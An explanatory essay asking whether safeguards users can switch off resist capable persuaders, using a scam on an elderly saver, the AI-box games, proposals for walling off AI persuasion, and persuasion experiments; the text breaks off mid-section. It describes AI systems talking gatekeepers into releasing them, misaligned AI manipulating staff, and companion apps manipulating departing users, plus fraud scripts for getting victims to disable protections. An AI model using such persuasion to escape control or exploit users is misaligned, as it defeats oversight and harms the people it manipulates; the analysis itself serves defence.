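# Can a Protection That the User Can Switch Off Stop a Capable Persuader?

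## Protections that a user can switch off

A user-reversible protection is a safeguard that the protected person can choose to lift, either at once or after some steps. Examples include malware scanners on phones, spam filters and many of the holds that banks place on unusual payments. Designers let users lift these protections because every filter sometimes catches the wrong thing, and people usually know better than the software what they want to do with their own phone or money. But somebody who can talk a person into sending money may also be able to talk them into first turning off the software that blocks the payment. This worry is greater if the persuader is an AI system that argues better than most people.

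### Joan and the caller

Suppose Joan is a 74-year-old retired bookkeeper with $180,000 in savings. She has a guardian, which is an AI system or other software that warns, filters or blocks on a user's behalf. Hers screens her messages and holds any transfer above $2,000 until she lifts the hold. She gets a call from a persuader, meaning an AI system or human who is trying to get her to act against her own interests. The caller claims to work in her bank's fraud department and says that thieves have got into her account and she has to move her savings to a safe one within the hour.

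The call follows a common script described in *False alarm, real scam* (2025), by staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The impostor invents an emergency and keeps the victim on the phone, partly so that no calmer friend or relative can step in. The impostor then gives very specific instructions, which the FTC warns always involve moving money. Joan's caution helps the caller, because fake security alerts work best on people who worry about security, a point the FTC makes about older adults in particular. Because she thinks she is rescuing her savings, she may lose everything in her accounts.

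According to the FTC, people aged 60 and over who each lost more than $100,000 to such impostors reported combined losses of $55 million in 2020 and $445 million in 2024. The FBI's 2025 figure for people of that age was $7.75 billion across 201,266 complaints, according to the trade outlet HousingWire, but it covers many other kinds of online crime, including $3.52 billion in investment fraud. Both agencies' figures exclude losses that victims did not report.

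With the guardian in place, the caller needs Joan to do the unlocking as well as the transfer. *Beware of Malware* (2025), a customer notice from the Indonesian bank BCA, describes a similar two-step scam on phones. Fraudsters pose as government officials and send a link to a page that looks like Google's app store. They then talk the victim into disabling Play Protect, the scanner built into Android phones. After that, the victim installs the malicious app. Forsythe (2026), who manages app safety for Android at Google, writes in *Android developer verification* that scammers stay on the line and coach people through steps like these.

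Turning the guardian off, unlike sending the money, does not by itself cost Joan anything. The caller can also give her a separate false reason to do it, such as that the thieves have infected the guardian or that its hold is keeping her savings in danger. Joan may therefore agree easily, so it is unclear how much harder the guardian makes the caller's task.

### The unlock path

An unlock path is the full sequence of steps someone must take to lift a protection, including any required places, times and approvals. Joan, for example, might have to open the settings, enter a PIN, wait until the next morning and then confirm.

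Contract law has a similar idea. In *Regulating Opt-Out*, Ayres (2012) gave the name "altering rules" to the conditions people must meet to replace a default, which is a legal rule that applies unless the parties arrange otherwise. An altering rule can set who must agree, what words they must use, and where and when the change counts. It can also require them to give reasons. A cooling-off period for contracts signed on the doorstep is a familiar example. Some of Ayres's questions apply directly here, although he was concerned with contracting parties and judges who make mistakes, and with lawmakers who want to discourage certain terms, rather than with a stranger coaching one of the parties by phone.

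He asks, for instance, whether a given condition is the only way out of a default or one of several. Most legal defaults have several ways out, and Joan's guardian may too. If so, the easiest one determines how hard the guardian is to switch off. If the app imposes a day's wait but the company's helpline will turn the guardian off on request, her unlock path takes only as long as a call to the helpline.

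Ayres also asks whether people can change the conditions themselves. He observed that opening an attachment in Microsoft's email program Outlook took two clicks, but only one after a user unticked a box in the confirmation window. A day's wait gives Joan very little protection if she can set it to zero in a menu. She could put a second wait in front of the menu, but a caller could ask her to remove that one first. The same problem recurs with each added wait until she reaches a condition that she cannot change, so the strength of her protection depends on that condition.

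### Degrees of reversibility

Protections vary a great deal in how much of the decision they leave with the user alone. From loosest to tightest, Joan's guardian could offer:

- Advice she may ignore. The screen shows a warning that the call looks like fraud, and the transfer goes through if she sends it. She has nothing to unlock, so the caller still needs only the transfer.
- A switch that works at once. She turns the guardian off in the settings while the caller waits on the line.
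- A switch that works after a waiting period, a fixed time between her request and the moment the protection comes off. Google began in August 2026 to roll out a one-day wait before Android users can install apps from unverified developers, as TechRepublic's *Google Tightens Android Sideloading* (2026) reported.
- A switch that needs a place or a second person. Joan has to go to a bank branch, or her daughter has to agree. The latter is second-party approval.
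- A restriction that nobody can lift for a binding period, a stretch of time in which it stays on whatever Joan says or does.

GAMSTOP, the scheme through which people in Great Britain block themselves from online gambling, is a real example of a protection with a binding period. Under its terms of May 2026, users choose a minimum period of six months, one year or five years, and they cannot end it early. After that, they can have the block switched off by contacting the scheme and waiting at least 24 hours. If they don't, it stays on for up to seven more years. GAMSTOP mainly protects people against their own later wishes, so it applies to Joan's case only by analogy.

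Ayres calls the rules in the middle of this range "sticky" defaults. People can opt out of them, but only by meeting conditions that lawmakers have deliberately made difficult. He recommends them where the concern about harm to others or to the contracting parties is too weak to justify an outright prohibition.

Second-party approval is a borderline case of a user-reversible protection, because Joan must still decide to lift it but also needs someone else to agree. She can in practice lift it herself if her daughter approves whatever she asks for, but not if her daughter would refuse. The order of the list is rough for similar reasons. A month's wait may hold Joan back more than needing approval from a nephew who says yes to everything.

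Whether Joan can switch off a protection depends on who must agree, when she tries and which channel she uses. If lifting a hold requires second-party approval, Joan cannot lift it alone, but she and her daughter can do so together, and a caller who learns this may ring the daughter. A one-day wait works as well as a binding period against a caller who has only this afternoon, but it is a small obstacle to one who has spent four months becoming Joan's friend. The date matters even more under GAMSTOP's terms. Someone who has chosen automatic renewal of a five-year block can turn the renewal off only in the last six months of a period, so a persuader who turned up in the second year would have to wait until then to ask for this. The channel matters because the guardian may refuse to switch off when Joan asks from the phone that the caller is using to coach her, yet agree when she asks at a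 branch counter.

### Five ways to fail through the user

A persuader needs Joan to make the protection fail, which she can do in five ways: by ignoring it, overriding it once, disabling it, going around it, or never turning it on. A guardian can also fail without her involvement, if it has bugs or a thief hacks it.

Joan can ignore advice by carrying on, whether or not she reads the warning. She can override a block by lifting the hold for one transfer, which leaves the guardian on for the next. If the caller persuades her just once to disable the guardian, she loses its protection for everything afterwards, including next week's transfer and the messages it would have screened in between. Designers can limit this by having the guardian switch back on after a set time. Under Android's new procedure, as Forsythe describes it, users can allow apps from unverified developers for seven days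 or indefinitely. In either case, they still see a warning, but they can tap past it.

People also disable protections without knowing what they do. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2021) argue in *Rethinking Nudge* that people tend to stay with a default when opting out takes a lot of mechanical effort. When it takes a lot of effort to learn what the default does, they may opt out uninformed, which makes the default "slippery". The paper is about default rules as a tool of public policy and doesn't involve a fraudster. Joan's position is probably worse, because the caller is explaining the guardian to her.

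A user can go around a protection by leaving it on and acting where it doesn't apply. Joan could send the money from an old account at another bank, or from a tablet without the guardian installed. The FTC has reports of people over 60 who emptied their retirement accounts as well as their bank accounts, so a hold on one account may protect only part of Joan's money. GAMSTOP has the same gap. It binds operators licensed in Great Britain, and its terms state that it cannot keep anyone away from gambling businesses that do not take part.

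The remaining failure is that the user never sets up the protection, which can happen without a persuader. Joan may have skipped the guardian when she set up the phone, or meant to set it up later. GAMSTOP likewise does nothing for a gambler who has not registered.

Only overriding and disabling require the user to unlock the protection. Adding a waiting period or a required visit to the branch makes those two harder, but not the other three. Going around the protection may even become more common if callers learn that it is now the quickest way to get the money.

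### What cannot be undone

An irreversible restriction is one that Joan cannot lift, either for a time or for good. An irreversible harm is a loss that nobody can repair, such as savings that have passed through several accounts and left the country. Neither implies the other. Joan can turn her guardian back on ten minutes after she turned it off, but the money she transferred in those ten minutes may be gone for ever. A hold that she cannot lift until tomorrow usually does temporary harm, such as delaying her payment to the roofer, but it can do lasting harm if it makes her lose the flat she was about to buy.

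So it matters which act a designer adds friction to, meaning extra steps, effort or waiting that don't forbid the act. Ayres found that Windows always showed a confirmation box when a user moved a file to the Recycle Bin, where it could still be recovered, but showed none when a keyboard shortcut deleted the file permanently. A guardian that required three confirmations before Joan could turn it off, but none before she emptied her account, would repeat this mistake.

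### Reasons, manipulation and coercion

The caller can try to influence Joan in several ways, which require different defences. Persuasion by reasons means giving her considerations that are really relevant to her choice and letting her weigh them. Her daughter does this when she explains why she needs a loan and asks Joan to lift the hold.

Manipulation is harder to define. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) groups philosophers' accounts into roughly three families. The first holds that manipulation bypasses reason, for instance because the target does not notice the influence. This covers subliminal advertising but not nagging or guilt trips, which are hard to miss. The second treats manipulation as trickery, an attempt to give someone a false belief, a misplaced emotion or a bad reason that seems good. This leaves out peer pressure, which may involve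 no deceit. The third treats it as pressure that falls short of coercion, which leaves out pure misdirection. A workable definition combines the last two and treats manipulation as influence by trickery or non-coercive pressure. Critics object that this does not explain what the two have in common, but that matters little for judging a guardian, since tricks and guilt trips need separate remedies anyway. A caller could also manipulate someone effectively without lying, by choosing true facts that mislead.

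Coercion works through threats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* sets out the standard analysis, Robert Nozick's from 1969, in six conditions. In Joan's case, they are that (1) the caller aims to keep her from leaving the guardian on, (2) the caller tells her something, (3) the message is that if she leaves it on, the caller will bring about a consequence that makes doing so less attractive, (4) she finds this credible, (5) she turns the guardian off, and (6) part of her reason is to make the consequence less likely. If she hangs up and leaves the guardian on, then on Nozick's view the caller has attempted coercion but has not coerced her, though some philosophers would call the attempt coercion.

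By this test, the story about thieves in the account is manipulation, because the caller attributes the danger to other people. "Turn it off or I will have you arrested" is coercion if she gives in, even though the caller could never carry out the threat, because she only has to find it credible. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that coercion interferes with the options a person has, while manipulation corrupts the way she chooses among them.

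A threat also differs from an offer in that it proposes to make someone worse off than some baseline if she refuses. Nozick saw that the baseline can be ambiguous. In his example, a slave-owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip one day's beating in return for a service. Similarly, a caller might ring Joan twenty times a day for a month, then promise to stop if she turns the guardian off. This is an offer if the baseline is what she has come to expect, but a threat if the baseline is how people ought to treat her. Nozick would use the baseline that Joan herself prefers, which is surely the one without the calls, so the promise would count as a threat.

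One phone call can contain all of this, and a guardian that helps with one part may be useless for another. A warning that the caller's number does not belong to Joan's bank may be enough to expose a trick. It does much less against a threat to hurt her grandson, because she may know she will lose the money and send it anyway.

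## The argument that such a protection changes nothing

The reduction argument extends the worry about Joan's caller to every user-reversible protection. It claims that the protection leaves the user facing the original persuasion contest, now over the off-switch. Applied to Joan, it goes like this:

1. Joan can lift the guardian's hold by her own decision.
2. A capable enough persuader can get Joan to do anything within her power.
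3. Lifting the hold is within her power while the persuader is dealing with her.
4. So the guardian fails against that persuader.

This numbered version is a reconstruction. People usually make the argument in a sentence or two, and mostly about an AI locked in a computer.

The guardian's design lets Joan lift the hold, but with a one-day wait, lifting it is not within her power during the call. Similarly, a bank manager cannot open a time-locked vault before the set hour, whatever anyone tells him.

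The words "capable enough" also matter, because the argument doesn't require that such a persuader exists. Someone who accepts every step but thinks nobody is that persuasive yet can still sensibly install the guardian.

### Three different conclusions

People draw at least three conclusions from this argument, often without separating them:

- The guardian adds nothing.
- The guardian is only as strong as Joan's resistance to the request to unlock it.
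- The guardian's value vanishes as the persuader's ability grows without limit.

If the guardian adds nothing, Joan is as likely to lose her savings with it as without it. The premises support this only for a persuader who can get her to do anything, since he would get the money either way. They don't show that it holds for an ordinary fraudster, who fails with some of the people he rings and might fail with more if he had to persuade each of them to switch off the guardian as well as hand over the money.

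The claim about Joan's resistance holds whether or not the persuader is brilliant. If the guardian works properly and Joan has no way around it, the money cannot leave until she unlocks, so her chance of losing it cannot be higher than her chance of unlocking. That chance could be 2% or 98%, so the claim is no objection to having a guardian. Someone would have to measure the chance to find out how good the guardian is.

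The claim about unlimited ability describes a trend, but it doesn't establish how fast the guardian's value falls or how far along that trend today's persuaders are. A guardian can still be useful even if a capable enough persuader could defeat it, just as a safe is worth buying even though it can be drilled open with enough effort.

### The chance of harm

A simple formula helps to keep these conclusions apart. Let u be the chance that the persuader gets the unlock, and h the chance that Joan then does the harmful act, which here means sending the money. Then

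chance of harm = u × h.

Suppose the caller would have a 0.6 chance of succeeding without the guardian. This number and those in the examples below are made up.

If unlocking and sending are independent, and the caller succeeds at each with a chance of 0.6, the chance of harm falls to 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The guardian has then prevented 40% of the losses. With the same assumptions, the result for weaker and stronger persuaders is:

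| Chance of harm without the guardian | Chance of harm with it | Share of losses prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.09 | 70% |
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 40% |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 1% |

The gain disappears as u and h both approach 1, which is the claim about unlimited ability. But this happens only if the persuader's skill pushes both to 1. If something else keeps u at 0.3, such as a step that Joan often cannot complete, the chance of harm cannot rise above 0.3, however skilled the persuader becomes.

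Independence is a generous assumption. Suppose instead that people unlock only if the caller has already won them over. Then u is 0.6, but everyone who unlocks also sends the money, so h is 1. The chance of harm is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, the same as without the guardian. So the guardian can be useless even against a mediocre persuader, who fails with four people in ten, if the same people fall for both requests.

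Suppose that of 100 people in Joan's position, 60 would send the money if nothing stopped them and 60 would unlock the guardian. If unlocking doesn't change anyone's willingness to send, between 20 and 60 people would do both. The number would be 20 if the people who unlock most readily were the ones most careful with money, which seems unlikely. The caller's story about thieves in the account is a reason for both acts, so each person will probably either believe it and do both or doubt it and do neither, which would put the number nearer to 60.

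The overlap should shrink if unlocking introduces something the caller's story didn't cover. For example, Joan might read a warning that describes the call she is on, or have a night to think it over. Some people who were ready to send the money would then stop at the unlock.

A guardian could also make things worse. Joan loses nothing directly by turning it off, so u might be 0.9. If people who have just done one thing the caller asked find it harder to refuse the next, h might rise to 0.7. The chance of harm would then be 0.63, slightly more than with no guardian. Whether this happens is an empirical question.

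The formula also leaves out ways around the guardian. If a caller who fails to get the unlock still has a chance g of getting the money by another route, such as Joan's account at a second bank, the chance of harm is u × h + (1 − u) × g. With u and h at 0.6 and g at 0.2, that is 0.44 instead of 0.36.

### The AI in the box

The argument comes from a debate about whether people could safely lock up an AI much cleverer than themselves. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in *Technological Singularity* (1993) that they could not. He asked readers to imagine being locked at home with a narrow data link to masters who thought a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, he wrote, the readers could no doubt come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. satchlj quoted this passage in a forum post and wondered whether anyone had had a really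 new insight into the broad problem since.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, turned the argument into a game. *AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002) gives the exchange that led to it. One person proposes keeping the AI in sealed hardware until its makers are convinced that it is safe. The other replies that the AI would convince them, because "Humans are not secure." The first insists that he could always say no.

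In the game, Yudkowsky played the AI and a volunteer played the gatekeeper, who alone could let it out. They talked by private text chat for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper did not release the AI, Yudkowsky paid him $10, or $20 in the second game. Nathan Russell played in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July, and both let the AI out. In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky reported three more games that he played after people began offering stakes of thousands of dollars. He won one and lost two, then stopped playing.

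Yudkowsky has never published what was said. He explained on the same mailing list that readers of a transcript would decide they "wouldn't have been convinced by that" (Yudkowsky 2002). He thought that people who don't know what happened to the gatekeeper would find it harder to believe that it could not happen to them. Another subscriber, Michael Wiik, objected that he could not see what such games would prove, since the person playing the AI might lie, even in agreeing to the rules. Yudkowsky answered that the gatekeeper has the last word on whether anyone broke the rules and has to announce the release himself. This deals with cheating by the AI's player, but outsiders still have to take the gatekeeper's word that he gave in for reasons that would also apply outside a game.

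The results do show that some people who feel certain they cannot be persuaded are wrong. Yudkowsky's stated policy on his rules page was to play only with people who advocated boxing an AI and said they could not imagine how even a superhuman one would persuade them. Two such people gave in to a human over text, with a little money depending on their refusal. So if Joan says she would never turn off her guardian for a stranger, her confidence is weak evidence that she wouldn't.

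The results don't show how often this would happen. The players volunteered, so they may have been unusually open to clever arguments, or unusually stubborn. The last three seemed to Yudkowsky to be curious rather than sincerely convinced that they would hold out. All five faced the same opponent. Even if they had been a random sample of the public, three releases in five games would be compatible with a true release rate between about 15% and 95%. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

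The games are also a poor model of Joan's guardian. Letting the AI out was itself the harm, so the gatekeeper made one decision where Joan makes two, and the games could at most tell us something about u. And the rules that Yudkowsky wrote after the first two games exclude most of what a designer could put in an unlock path. Under these rules:

- The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up, whereas Joan can hang up.
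- If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI's player can declare that the week has passed.
- The gatekeeper may not consult friends or make the AI talk to a committee.

These rules make sense for testing someone's claim that he could always say no. But that also means games played under them provide no evidence about waiting periods or approval by a second party. Yudkowsky suggested a committee of gatekeepers as a variant for others to try.

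The rules restrict the persuader as well. He may not offer real money or make real threats, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words that release the AI doesn't count. The gatekeeper may drop out of character and refuse without giving a reason. A real AI with a real motive would have more ways to persuade, as would a real fraudster.

On the forum of the role-playing game Eclipse Phase, Arenamontanus passed on a colleague's counterexample. Many prisoners presumably argue for their release, yet few get out that way. A prison has a system of checks, with penalties for disloyal jailers, and a system can be much harder to convince than a person. Prisoners are not superhuman persuaders, and Arenamontanus granted that some escape, but the example still suggests that "humans are not secure" is a weaker objection to relying on an institution than to relying on one person at a keyboard.

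### Whether a persuader can get anything at all

The premise that a persuader can get Joan to do anything within her power is stronger than what most people who worry about AI persuasion believe. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) describes an extreme case, which it calls super-persuasion, as the ability to reliably convince most humans of any viewpoint within a single conversation. Even this is weaker than the premise, because it doesn't cover everyone, and people who are convinced of a view don't always act on it, as with smokers who believe they should stop but keep smoking.

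The 2026 forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* treats the danger as serious but puts a lower limit on what persuasion can do. It predicts that a powerful AI could get most people to do something slightly crazy, such as turning against a trusted adviser, but probably could not make them believe that 1 + 1 = 3.

People may also be hard to manipulate in general. *Risks from AI persuasion*, a forum essay from the time of GPT-3, points out that our ancestors probably gained by manipulating others and by resisting manipulation. If so, evolution should have left few easy ways for an untrusted stranger to change what people do in important matters. The essay adds that past attempts to develop extreme forms of manipulation, such as the American programme MKUltra, had little success, though its author suspects that nobody ran MKUltra very carefully.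 Another forum post, *reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots*, judged that hyper-persuasion of individuals was unlikely to be a serious threat at the time of writing.

A defender of the reduction argument can reply well by giving up the word "anything". The caller needs Joan to do only two ordinary things, change a setting and make a transfer, and he has a story in which both are sensible. He doesn't need her to believe that 1 + 1 = 3. Evolution doesn't help her much either, because it prepared people to deal with other people. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that an AI could plausibly discover manipulation strategies quite unlike the ones we are prepared for. An AI can also spend far more time on one person than is practical for a fraudster, and *Risks from AI persuasion* regards personal attention as the main thing existing persuasion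 lacks.

In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky also replies to people who cannot think of anything that would persuade them. He writes that their brain has searched for a path and not yet found one, which doesn't mean that none exists. This seems right, but it only establishes that some sequence of words might work on Joan. The persuader still has to find those words during the call, with what he knows about her. To conclude that Joan will unlock the guardian, and not just that she might, a defender of the argument needs a premise about how reliably persuaders succeed, which has to come from measurement.

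A persuader that often fails could still make the guardian nearly useless, if the people it persuades to send money would also unlock the guardian. *Risks from AI persuasion* defines "highly competent persuasion" by a test in which someone is told that an AI may lie to them and show them fake videos, and then talks to it for as long as they like. The AI passes if, about half the time, the person ends up trusting it above other sources for at least the next few days. If Joan trusted a caller that much, she would probably unlock the guardian and send the money too. Then u would be about 0.5 and h close to 1, so the guardian would prevent almost nothing, although half the people in her position would have been safe without it.

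### Getting past the guardian first

The discussion so far starts with the caller already on the line. But if Joan's guardian screens her calls as well as her messages, the persuader has to get past it before he can ask her for anything. Let r be the chance that he gets through. The chance of harm is then r × u × h, which is 0.12 if r is 0.2, u is 0.6 and h is 1. In this example the off-switch gives Joan no protection, since everyone who unlocks also pays, but the guardian still prevents four-fifths of the losses because most callers never speak to her.

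The best objection to the claim that a reversible protection adds nothing is probably that the persuader must get past the screening before he can ask Joan to turn it off. *Risks from AI persuasion* accordingly lists filters that separate manipulative content from useful information as a possible defence. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* goes further for super-persuasive systems, calling for extreme limits on the flow of information inside any company that uses one.

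The defender can reply that the caller has other ways to reach Joan. He can send a letter, knock on her door, or work through a neighbour he has already convinced. If the guardian blocked all of these, it would cut her off from much of ordinary life, and she might well turn it off for that reason, even if no one persuaded her to.

The guardian must also be able to recognise manipulation. A hopeful argument from forum discussions is that an attacker who picks a message because it will mislead Joan has predicted its effect on her, so a guardian with the same abilities and information should be able to predict it too. The guardian can then block the message or explain the error without needing to work out whether the sender is malicious.

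The guardian works best when the message leads to a false belief about something checkable, such as whether the caller works for Joan's bank. It works less well if the attacker writes several natural-looking messages and sends whichever will move her furthest in the direction he wants, because the guardian sees only the one he sent. It may need to see many messages before it can tell a steady push from an honest conversation in which Joan is changing her mind for good reasons. On some moral and philosophical questions, neither Joan nor the guardian may be able to identify the error.

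In *LLM Wardens* (2026), advice from models much weaker than the persuader helped people avoid manipulation, which suggests that a less capable guardian can still be worth having. But the argument from equal abilities does not apply to such a guardian.

Screening also does nothing if the persuader is a system that Joan already relies on. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a politician whose AI gives excellent advice for months and then tells one lie in the same helpful tone. The guardian would have let such an AI through long ago, and the AI might even be the guardian itself.

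### What the request gives away

An attempt at persuasion can also backfire by alerting somebody. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that an AI that needs human help with a plan risks leaking part of it with each attempt, because some people are harder to persuade than others. In Joan's case, the leak might be the request to unlock. A real bank has little reason to ask her to turn off her guardian, so a caller who asks for this gives her reason to suspect him.

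How much he has told her depends on how often honest people ask for the same thing. Suppose that 1 in 100 of the calls she gets about her money is fraudulent, and that 90% of the fraudsters ask her to turn off the guardian. If only 1 in 1,000 honest callers asks, a call with such a request has about a 90% chance of being fraudulent. But if the guardian often blocks legitimate payments, more honest callers will ask, because they want their money. If 2 in 100 of them ask, the chance drops to about 31%. These numbers are invented too, but in general, the more often honest callers ask, the weaker the request is as evidence of fraud. Each false alarm stops a payment that Joan wanted to make and makes the next fraudster's excuse more believable.

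The defender replies that a skilled persuader doesn't have to ask the user to switch the protection off. In Yudkowsky's original exchange, the AI makes the gatekeeper want to release it rather than begging for release. A persuader could likewise leave Joan annoyed with her guardian, so that she turns it off next week, apparently on her own initiative. If the persuader is an adviser she trusts, a suggestion to turn it off may look like all his other good suggestions.

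The warning is also of little use if only Joan gets it, because by then she may believe the caller. The guardian could tell her that the request looks like fraud, but a user-reversible protection has to switch off if she insists. The warning is more useful to someone the caller hasn't spoken to, such as her daughter or a bank clerk, but it may reach them too late unless something delays the unlock.

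### Keeping the listener away from the switch

Some contributors to AI safety forums accept that AI may become very persuasive and look for ways to limit the effects. Most of their proposals are for AI companies, whose staff may be the first to talk to a highly persuasive system.

Some measures would weaken the persuasion itself. Staff would see only text at first, then images, sound and video if all went well. A weaker model would paraphrase the system's answers before anyone read them, in the hope of removing whatever made the wording so effective. Sessions would be short, with compulsory breaks. These measures depend on persuasion being gradual, and would do little against a system that could win someone over in a sentence or two.

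Another proposal removes the power to act on persuasion instead of trying to prevent the persuasion itself. The company would appoint a few people to talk to new systems and give them no other access, so they could not change code or permissions. Even if the AI convinced them that it should go free, they could not free it. They would work in pairs, and one would approve each answer before the other saw it. This proposal rejects the reduction argument's premise that the person talking to the AI can lift the protection.

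Joan cannot divide the roles this way, because she both answers the phone and owns the money. Her closest equivalent is second-party approval from a daughter who is not on the call. Like the companies' version, this works only if persuasion doesn't spread from one person to the next. If the caller can get Joan to argue his case well enough, her daughter may approve the unlock without ever hearing from him.

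*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* suggests using AI systems with conflicting goals to expose one another's lies, and keeping copies of the same system from coordinating through a large shared memory. It expresses little confidence in either measure. The systems might collude, and a person who sees two trusted advisers contradict each other may stop believing either or side with the wrong one.

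Nobody can yet test such defences against a superhuman persuader. One suggestion is to let a weak language model stand in for the human, train a stronger one to steer it towards a chosen outcome, and see which defences stop it. But the stronger model would probably discover strings of text that confuse language models and would mean nothing to Joan.

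## What experiments show about AI persuaders and ignorable warnings

Researchers have begun to measure how reliably AI systems persuade people, and a few have also measured how much a simple warning helps. Most participants were paid volunteers typing to a chatbot, so applying the results to Joan and her caller takes some guesswork.

### How far AI shifts opinions

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these tests, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Between October 2025 and May 2026, their four preregistered experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people.

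In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The persuader was either a human or a commercial AI model such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and the researchers didn't tell people which. The researchers instructed the AI to persuade by providing information. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

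The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. They included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. There were also 19 professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who had typically had about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The AI beat every group:

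| Human persuaders | Shift compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Afterwards, 43 of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

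The AI lost its lead only when the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. Without these limits, it sent about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. With them, it did no better than the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points, give or take 1.7.

The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how many factual claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted the shift in opinion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Readers could hardly tell which claims were false.

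This gives designers a reason to consider limiting how much a persuader can send and how fast. A phone call already limits both to some extent, because an AI speaking at a normal pace can't say 294 words in a second. An AI caller may therefore have less of an advantage over an ordinary fraudster than these results suggest. But the experiments used only text, and a voice may help a persuader in other ways.

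### From an opinion to an act

At full speed, the AI shifted opinions by about 13 points compared with the control group. That is a large effect for 15 minutes, but changing people's opinions is far from getting them to act.

One reason is that we can't tell from an average how many people changed their minds. Everyone might have moved by 13 points, which could leave most of their decisions unchanged. Or 13 people in 100 might have moved from one end of the scale to the other while the rest didn't move. To judge Joan's guardian, we would need to know how many people a persuader can get to act.

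The closest figure is for people who initially opposed a proposal. After talking to the AI, 48% of them supported the proposal, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders. So even the best persuader in the study failed with more than half of these people, although they only had to change a rating on a scale and gave up nothing by doing so.

In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a chat with an AI or a canvasser. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI increased it by about 21 pence, more than three times as much.

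This is real behaviour, but the most anyone could lose was £1, and it went to a well-known charity that many people are glad to support. Joan's caller, by contrast, wants her life savings for himself. The paper also cites earlier work that found no correlation between the effects of AI persuasion on attitudes and on behaviour, so a system that is very good at changing opinions may be less good at getting people to act.

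The donation may resemble the unlock more than the transfer, since switching off the guardian is more like giving away 21 pence than sending $180,000. If so, skilled AI persuasion would raise u, the chance of the unlock, more than h, the chance of the transfer after the unlock. But nobody in the experiment had software advising them against donating.

The effects also faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on the people who answered a follow-up survey had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When people from the donation experiment got another £1 about four and a half months later, their earlier conversation had no detectable effect on how much they donated. Fading hardly matters to a caller who wants the money within the hour. It would matter more if Joan had to wait before unlocking, but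 the survey doesn't show how much of the effect is left after a day.

The experiments left out much of what a fraudster does. Nobody pretended to be from a bank, invented an emergency or spent four months becoming a friend. But the participants had agreed to spend time talking, and they had little at stake. The 48% could therefore be higher or lower than what a caller could achieve with people like Joan.

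### When the user tries to leave

Joan can hang up on a caller, but he can also try to talk her out of hanging up. Some of the best evidence on this comes from companion apps, which offer users an AI friend or partner and often make more money the longer people stay. The evidence applies to Joan only by analogy, because leaving an app differs from keeping a guardian switched on.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular apps respond to a goodbye. They sent each app 200 farewells after short chats in which GPT-4o wrote the user's side. Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies were manipulative, with rates from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Some replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon or hinted at something they would miss. In others, the companion said it would suffer or acted as if the user needed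 its permission to go. The sixth app, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies, and including it lowers the overall share to 31%.

To test whether these replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. After a neutral reply, people stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages on average. If Jessie wrote "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The paper describes the increase in engagement as up to 14 times, but on these averages it is nearly 16 times for messages and about six times for time spent. The other four manipulative replies kept people for an average of 42 to 63 seconds.

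These multiples are large partly because people hardly stayed after a neutral goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations in which people had replied to the manipulation, and in 75% of them the person repeated that they were leaving. Many were being polite. So the manipulation delayed people more than it changed their minds.

A delay can still help a fraudster, who can use each extra minute to try something else. He may not need to build a relationship first. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after fifteen.

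Manipulation can also provoke a backlash. Another 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 out of 100 for a neutral goodbye, 70 for a companion that said it existed solely for the user, and 74 for one that grabbed the user's arm. But "one more thing", the tactic that held people longest, averaged only 43, which is not significantly different from the neutral goodbye. A persuader that learns from its results would probably end up using tactics like this one, so Joan can't count on getting annoyed enough to hang up.

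Longer relationships may bring other pressures. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Three of them described trouble with leaving:

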